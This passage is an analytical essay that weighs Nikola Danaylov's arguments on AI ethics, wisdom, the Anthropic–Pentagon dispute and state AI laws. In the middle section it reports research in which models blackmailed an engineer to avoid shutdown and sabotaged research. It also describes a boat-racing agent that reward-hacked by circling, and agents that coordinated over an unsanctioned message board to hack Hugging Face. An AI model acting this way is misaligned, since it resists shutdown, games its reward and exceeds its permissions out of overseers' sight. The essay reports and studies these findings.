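Gabriel's argument supports Danaylov against engineers who want to postpone ethics. It also counts against Danaylov's advice to settle the why first and leave the technology for later, because people may choose excellent values and then find that nobody knows how to build a system that follows them. Part of the argument is dated, since Gabriel wrote in 2020 that some moral theories require an agent to understand reasons, which was beyond most AI systems at the time, and language models now discuss reasons fluently. Researchers have begun to test whether those reasons guide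 what the models do.

### "A good why is also not enough"

In April 2026 a reader of *The AI Paradox* asked Danaylov whether a system could keep producing bad outcomes when everyone meant well and nothing was broken. Danaylov (2026) answered in *The Why Is a Discipline* that it could, and conceded that a good why is necessary but "not sufficient", as he had said of technology for years.

His first case is a hiring tool that Amazon began building in 2014. Danaylov says the company wanted to screen résumés without human bias. The tool learned from ten years of Amazon's own hiring, which had favored men, and it marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Reuters, which broke the story in 2018, described a plainer aim, to find the best applicants automatically. That aim is still reasonable, so the example still supports his argument, but it doesn't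 support his account of a progressive project gone wrong.

The second case is YouTube, whose engineers treated the time people spent watching as a sign that they valued what they saw. Danaylov cites the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who found in 2018 that recommendations kept getting more extreme, so that videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. He acknowledges later research that gives users' own choices a larger role. He also says that Facebook would be the wrong example, because its designers made it addictive on purpose. But it is doubtful that YouTube's purpose was pure either, since it sells advertising and so had a motive to maximize watch time.

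Danaylov explains both cases with Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it this wording. The law fits YouTube better than Amazon, whose tool copied a bias already in its data.

An example with invented numbers shows how the law works. A video service wants its viewers to be glad they watched, and it measures this by minutes watched. Lessons hold viewers for 10 minutes on average and leave 80% of them glad. Short clips hold them for 4 minutes and leave 30% glad. At first the service shows equal numbers of each. Then it installs software that maximizes minutes, and the software drops the clips. Later, someone invents a serial full of cliffhangers, which holds viewers for 25 minutes and leaves 20% of them glad.

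| What viewers see (invented numbers) | Average minutes | Viewers glad they watched |
|---|---|---|
| Half lessons, half clips | 7 | 55% |
| All lessons | 10 | 80% |
| One-fifth lessons, four-fifths cliffhangers | 22 | 32% |

Minutes watched rise at every step. At first they are a good guide, because the videos that hold people longest are also the ones they value most. That stops being true with cliffhangers, which the software selects because they increase minutes watched. A manager who looked only at minutes would think the service was better than ever.

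Danaylov's remedy is to keep examining and defending the why for as long as the system runs. That would not help this manager, whose purpose was already fine. The service needs to ask viewers whether they were glad they had watched, and Amazon needed to test its tool on pairs of résumés that differed only in the applicant's sex. Both are checks on the how, which Danaylov obscures by claiming that "nothing is broken", even though he also says that Amazon's training data was the problem.

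AI training has the same weakness, because a reward is a measure of what the developers want. Gabriel describes an agent that researchers trained to score points in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The agent learned to score highly by going around in circles, and never finished the race.

### Teaching a model reasons

Anthropic has run experiments that come close to directly testing Danaylov's view. In 2025 it reported that models from several companies, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to stop this. They think it happened mainly because Claude's safety training consisted mostly of conversations and did not prepare it to act on its own with software tools, so in unfamiliar situations it fell back on what it had learned from human writing, probably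 including science fiction about dangerous AIs. This explanation fits Danaylov's comparison of technology to a mirror well.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three scenarios designed to elicit blackmail, research sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar scenarios only reduced the rate to 15%. When they used examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

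Another set of training examples worked better still. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant, which faced none itself, gave thoughtful advice based on Claude's constitution. With only 3 million tokens (words or parts of words), this set cut the rate to around 1%, about as low as the researchers got with 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test. It also improved behavior on a broader assessment. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

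The experiments are strong evidence for Danaylov's view that reasons and stories matter, but they also show how much depends on technique. To produce the advice examples, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to match the constitution more closely. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%. The constitution was the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the researchers taught it. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work, and they can't rule out harmful behavior in situations they did not test. They also found that a model could answer differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe, so it may know the constitution without fully adopting it.

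Later evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies what happens inside models, work that is becoming more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out reasoning that people can check. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a several-day hack of the AI platform Hugging Face.

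Danaylov can fairly answer that a company made an ethical decision when it chose to run those agents before it could control them. But a company that waited would still need technical work to find out when its agents were safe to run.

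## Whether wisdom can keep pace with capability, and what he asks people to do

Danaylov believes most of the great dangers facing humanity arise because people are gaining technological power faster than the wisdom to use it. In the July 2021 talk, he listed climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics, soil erosion, plastic pollution and several others, and said they were "without exception the same problem". He argued that more power without more wisdom would widen the gap and make them all worse.

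Nuclear weapons fit this diagnosis best. Physicists went from discovering fission to building a bomb in under seven years, and in the eighty years since, governments have found no reliable way to remove the danger. Climate change fits less well. Danaylov has a fair complaint that we already have most of the technology we need to give up fossil fuels and are not using it enough. But solar panels became roughly 90% cheaper during the 2010s, which made the problem easier to solve without requiring any more wisdom.

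Natural pandemics hardly fit Danaylov's argument. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people when they had almost no power over disease, and smallpox ended after a worldwide vaccination campaign. A virus engineered in a laboratory would be a much better example. More power widens Danaylov's gap between power and wisdom almost by definition, but whether it makes a problem worse depends on what the power is for.

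The worry that wisdom won't keep pace with capability is much older than AI. In *AI Matters. Character and Culture Matter More!* (2024), Danaylov quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that each new power people win is also a power over people. Lewis, writing in 1943, meant that "man's power over nature" is usually the power of some people over others. In 2009 the biologist E. O. Wilson said that humanity had Paleolithic emotions, medieval institutions and godlike technology. In his April 2026 posts, Danaylov pairs "godlike technology" with a "stone age mind" but leaves out the institutions.

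### Whether wisdom scales

In *We Don't Need More. We Need Better*, Danaylov (2026) put this worry as a slogan: "Intelligence scales. Wisdom does not." The essay is a series of contrasts in which he asks for a better why instead of more AI, and better judgment instead of more data. He also writes that "More is inevitable", which is hard to reconcile with his statement to Philosophy Portal the same year that neither the speed nor the direction of technology is inevitable.

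Danaylov offers no measure of wisdom, and without one nobody can show that it grows more slowly than capability. His account of wisdom has also changed. In 2021 he described it as the ability to tell what we should want. In *HumAInity Is Genius, But Where's the Wisdom?* (Danaylov, 2024), he wrote that it requires humility, restraint and a long-term view. By May 2026 he was describing it as knowing when there is a formula and when there isn't. Someone could fit both later accounts and still want terrible things.

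Danaylov gives a reason to think so in *The AI Paradox*, where Socrates argued that human brains evolved to track small tribes and seasonal food, and are poorly suited to governing systems that span the planet. Socrates added that the benefits and harms of AI "climb the same curve".

Aviation is a good counterexample to both points. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found in 2024 that airline passengers' risk of death had fallen from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Pilots' stone age brains did not change in that time. Better engines and instruments explain part of the improvement, but airlines and governments also investigated crashes, published the causes and grounded unsafe planes. That took humility and restraint, and they kept the lessons in rules and training that outlast any one person. Danaylov could fairly reply that aviation learned from thousands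 of deaths, and that nobody can learn from a nuclear war in the same way.

AI systems have meanwhile become much better at forecasting, which people often count as part of wisdom. Wilson and Bash (2025), in *Q2 AI Benchmark Results*, compared ten human professionals with the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus in the spring of 2025. The professionals led by about 20 points per question, far too much to be luck. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that on questions from May to August the lead was 0.26 points, a statistical tie. In September AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. One of Metaculus's own bots had come 33rd in the spring cup, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

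ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI with superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), shows a similar change. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. As of October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and GPT-4.5 scored 0.101. By July 2026 AI had probably drawn level, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But *The copier line* points out that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters scored worse than if they had copied the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

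Models have made no such progress at judging which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had them choose the better research proposal from each of 92 pairs about AI safety. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers estimated that humans would reach 77%. In November, Wang (2026) reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* and found two newer models near chance and one below it. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so small differences mean little. One likely reason for the contrast is that a forecast can be checked within months, while it may take years to learn whether a research proposal was worthwhile.

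Neither skill is wisdom in Danaylov's original sense. Forecasting estimates how likely something is, and accurate estimates would also help a general plan an unjust war. Someone choosing between safety proposals has already accepted that AI should be safe. Danaylov wrote in May 2026 that there is no formula for predicting the future. A tie with ten professionals doesn't refute him, because they don't have a formula either. But he also listed dealing with uncertainty among the problems that computation cannot solve, and machines now handle at least some kinds of uncertainty as well as the best people do.

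In *Imagining and Building Wise Machines*, Johnson, Karimi, Bengio and colleagues (2024) agree with Danaylov that AI has become smarter without becoming equally wise. They define wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis cannot solve. Some are rules of thumb for the problem itself. Others are metacognitive, meaning that they help people manage their own thinking, for example by recognizing the limits of their knowledge or considering other people's perspectives. They think AI is especially weak at metacognition but discuss how to train and test it, so if they are right, this part of wisdom could scale.

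Their definition covers the humility Danaylov described in 2024 and his later idea of knowing when a formula applies. It does not cover knowing what to want, since a skilled swindler also considers how others see things. Anthropic's experiments on teaching models ethical reasons come closer, but they measured behavior in test scenarios, which is a narrow substitute for good judgment about which goals to pursue.

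### Leaving ChatGPT for Claude

Danaylov acted on his own advice at the end of February 2026. In *Why I Cancelled ChatGPT and Switched to Claude*, writing as Socrates (2026), he said he switched because of the companies' values, not their technology. By his account, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI took the deal "within hours". He called this "a civilizational fork in the road" and urged readers to switch too.

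Danaylov is right that Anthropic refused and that OpenAI announced an agreement on the night of 27 February, but they did not describe the choice as he does. The Pentagon said it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic wanted both limits in its contract. When the talks failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk.

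OpenAI said its own contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. Critics pointed out that the contract also allowed all lawful uses and relied heavily on existing law and policy, which a government can change or reinterpret. OpenAI answered that the contract referred to the rules in force when the company signed it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company added clearer language against surveillance of Americans. Both companies claimed nearly the same two limits but disagreed about how to secure them.

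Anthropic's position was also less absolute than Danaylov suggests. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defense but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them, so his objection was partly about what Danaylov calls the how.

Claude was already doing military work. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, and Palantir's Maven system, which reportedly ran Claude, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) covers press reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any,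 Claude had played in the school strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). This doesn't contradict Danaylov's reasons for switching, because he objected to surveillance and autonomous weapons, not to all military use. But anyone who switched to avoid supporting a company involved in war was mistaken.

Danaylov says the dispute was part of a pattern, and some of his evidence holds up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump political committee. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which comes to more than half a million people. But Danaylov gives no comparable figure for Claude, so the figure can't be used to judge which product is safer. He is wrong that OpenAI was the top spender behind a $125 million committee opposed to AI regulation. Brockman and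 his wife donated personally, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz was another of the largest donors. Anthropic has spent on politics too, giving $20 million to a group that favors regulation.

A single dispute can show something about a company's values, especially when a refusal is expensive. Anthropic risked a contract worth up to $200 million, along with other government business. But the refusal also brought it customers, and Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's store, so an outsider can't easily separate principle from good marketing. OpenAI's quick agreement is just as hard to interpret. The company may have wanted the business, or believed that working with the government from inside was the better way to set limits.

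Danaylov looked for a pattern only at OpenAI. Fortune reports that in 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. Anthropic had promised not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped the pledge in the same week as the Pentagon dispute, arguing that pausing alone would do little good if its competitors went ahead. A customer who judged Anthropic by the pledge would have reached a different verdict from one who judged it by the Pentagon dispute.

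He also thought customers had leverage, and cited the boycott campaign's figure of 1.5 million people who had cancelled or stopped using ChatGPT. Even if all of them had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $360 million a year, against revenue of about $13 billion in 2025. A boycott of that size might embarrass a company, but it is unlikely to change the company's military policy by itself.

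### The fight over state AI laws

Danaylov's politics are clearest when he writes about regulation. *IASEAI’25 vs. The AI Action Summit* (Danaylov, 2025), published in February 2025, compared two conferences in Paris, one that called for safety and international cooperation and one where Vice President J. D. Vance rejected tighter rules on American companies. Danaylov wrote that neither side was entirely right or wrong, but four months later he opposed a proposal without reservation.

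A House committee added a clause to the 2025 budget bill that would stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. ITPro's *A decade-long ban on AI laws is a "terrible idea"* explained that only Congress could then have legislated on AI. Danaylov, writing as Socrates (2025), called the clause a power grab in *Above the Law*. He accused Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft of backing the ban after technology leaders had publicly asked for regulation. He imagined a health app giving dangerous advice, or a car killing a pedestrian, with nobody held responsible.

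That picture was too bleak, because the House text made an exception for general laws that treat AI like any other product, so the pedestrian's family could probably still have sued. Supporters of the ban also reasonably argued that fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow, particularly for small companies. But the clause would have removed state rules without replacing them with national ones. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, noted that Congress seemed unable to act, which is the best argument for letting the states act.

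The Senate removed the clause in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Danaylov calls this an overwhelming rejection, but the count overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise fell through. By November, as UnHerd (2025) reported, the ban's supporters were trying to put it into a defense bill. That failed too. In December Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Danaylov added an update saying that the mechanism had changed but the objective had not. He was largely right, although an executive order can't repeal a state law, and the task force still has to persuade judges.

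The issue has since involved Anthropic, the company he recommended. The Next Web (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, described a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would override some state AI laws. Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Overriding some laws as part of a national system is much milder than a ten-year ban with nothing in its place, but Danaylov's 2025 and 2026 positions could still conflict on this kind of question.

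### Character or institutions

Danaylov usually puts character first. In 2019 he wrote that "we can’t really fix technology unless we fix ourselves first". In 2024 he argued that people who want to control AI have the problem backward, because humanity is the species that is out of control and its greatest challenge is to master itself.

But he has also made a good case for institutions. In *The Politics Story*, Danaylov (2021) defined politics as the story of the rules by which people live together. He thinks these rules determine whether technology concentrates wealth and power or spreads them. He warned that AI and robots could free the very rich from their dependence on other people's labor, which had given workers bargaining power. He compared good politics to the World Cup, where the losing teams accept the result because they agreed to the rules and are better off for having played.

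An example shows why the choice between the two remedies matters. Suppose two AI companies face the same decision, to be careful or race ahead. The table gives one company's gain in invented units.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

The company gains more by racing whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races too (1 instead of 0). The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

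Better character could solve this. If each company cared about the other's gain as much as its own, it would try to increase their combined gain. That is 6 if both are careful, 4 if only one is, and 2 if neither is, so each would be careful whatever the other did. But if only one company is that generous, it gets nothing while its rival gets 4, and it may not stay in business for long. Anthropic dropped its pledge because of a similar worry.

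A law could solve it without making anyone a better person. If companies were fined 2 units for racing, the gains from racing would fall from 4 and 1 to 2 and −1, and even a selfish company would choose to be careful. The same reasoning applies to countries, which is why Bess (2022), in *Introduction*, says that nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change need "planet-level strategies and instruments". But no government can fine all the others, so countries have to agree on rules and find a way to enforce them.

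Character matters again at that stage, because legislators must want the rule, inspectors must be honest, and companies must not buy their way out of it. Danaylov came close to combining the two remedies in *Steven Kotler on We Are As Gods* (Danaylov, 2026), where he endorsed Kotler's view that large-scale cooperation requires a shared why. Aviation suggests that this shared why can be modest. Airlines compete fiercely and governments distrust each other, but all of them want planes to stay in the air. Institutions can also do the continual checking of purposes that Danaylov called for in April 2026, because a regulator can require a company to test its product every year even if its managers don't want to examine their motives.

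Danaylov conflated ethical and political questions when he told Philosophy Portal that the most important choices about technology are ethical, "which is to say political". An ethical question is about what people ought to do, and a political one is also about who decides and who can make the others comply. Two people can agree that AI should not be used for mass surveillance and still disagree about whether a contract, a state law or an act of Congress should prevent it. Anthropic and OpenAI were in roughly that position in February.

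In the same interview he suggested judging technology by whether it produces more freedom or less. This test is useful but leaves open whose freedom counts. A state law on AI hiring tools, for example, restricts the companies that sell them and protects applicants from unfair rejection. Better character might make companies and applicants more willing to listen to each other, but they would still need a legislature or a court to decide between them.
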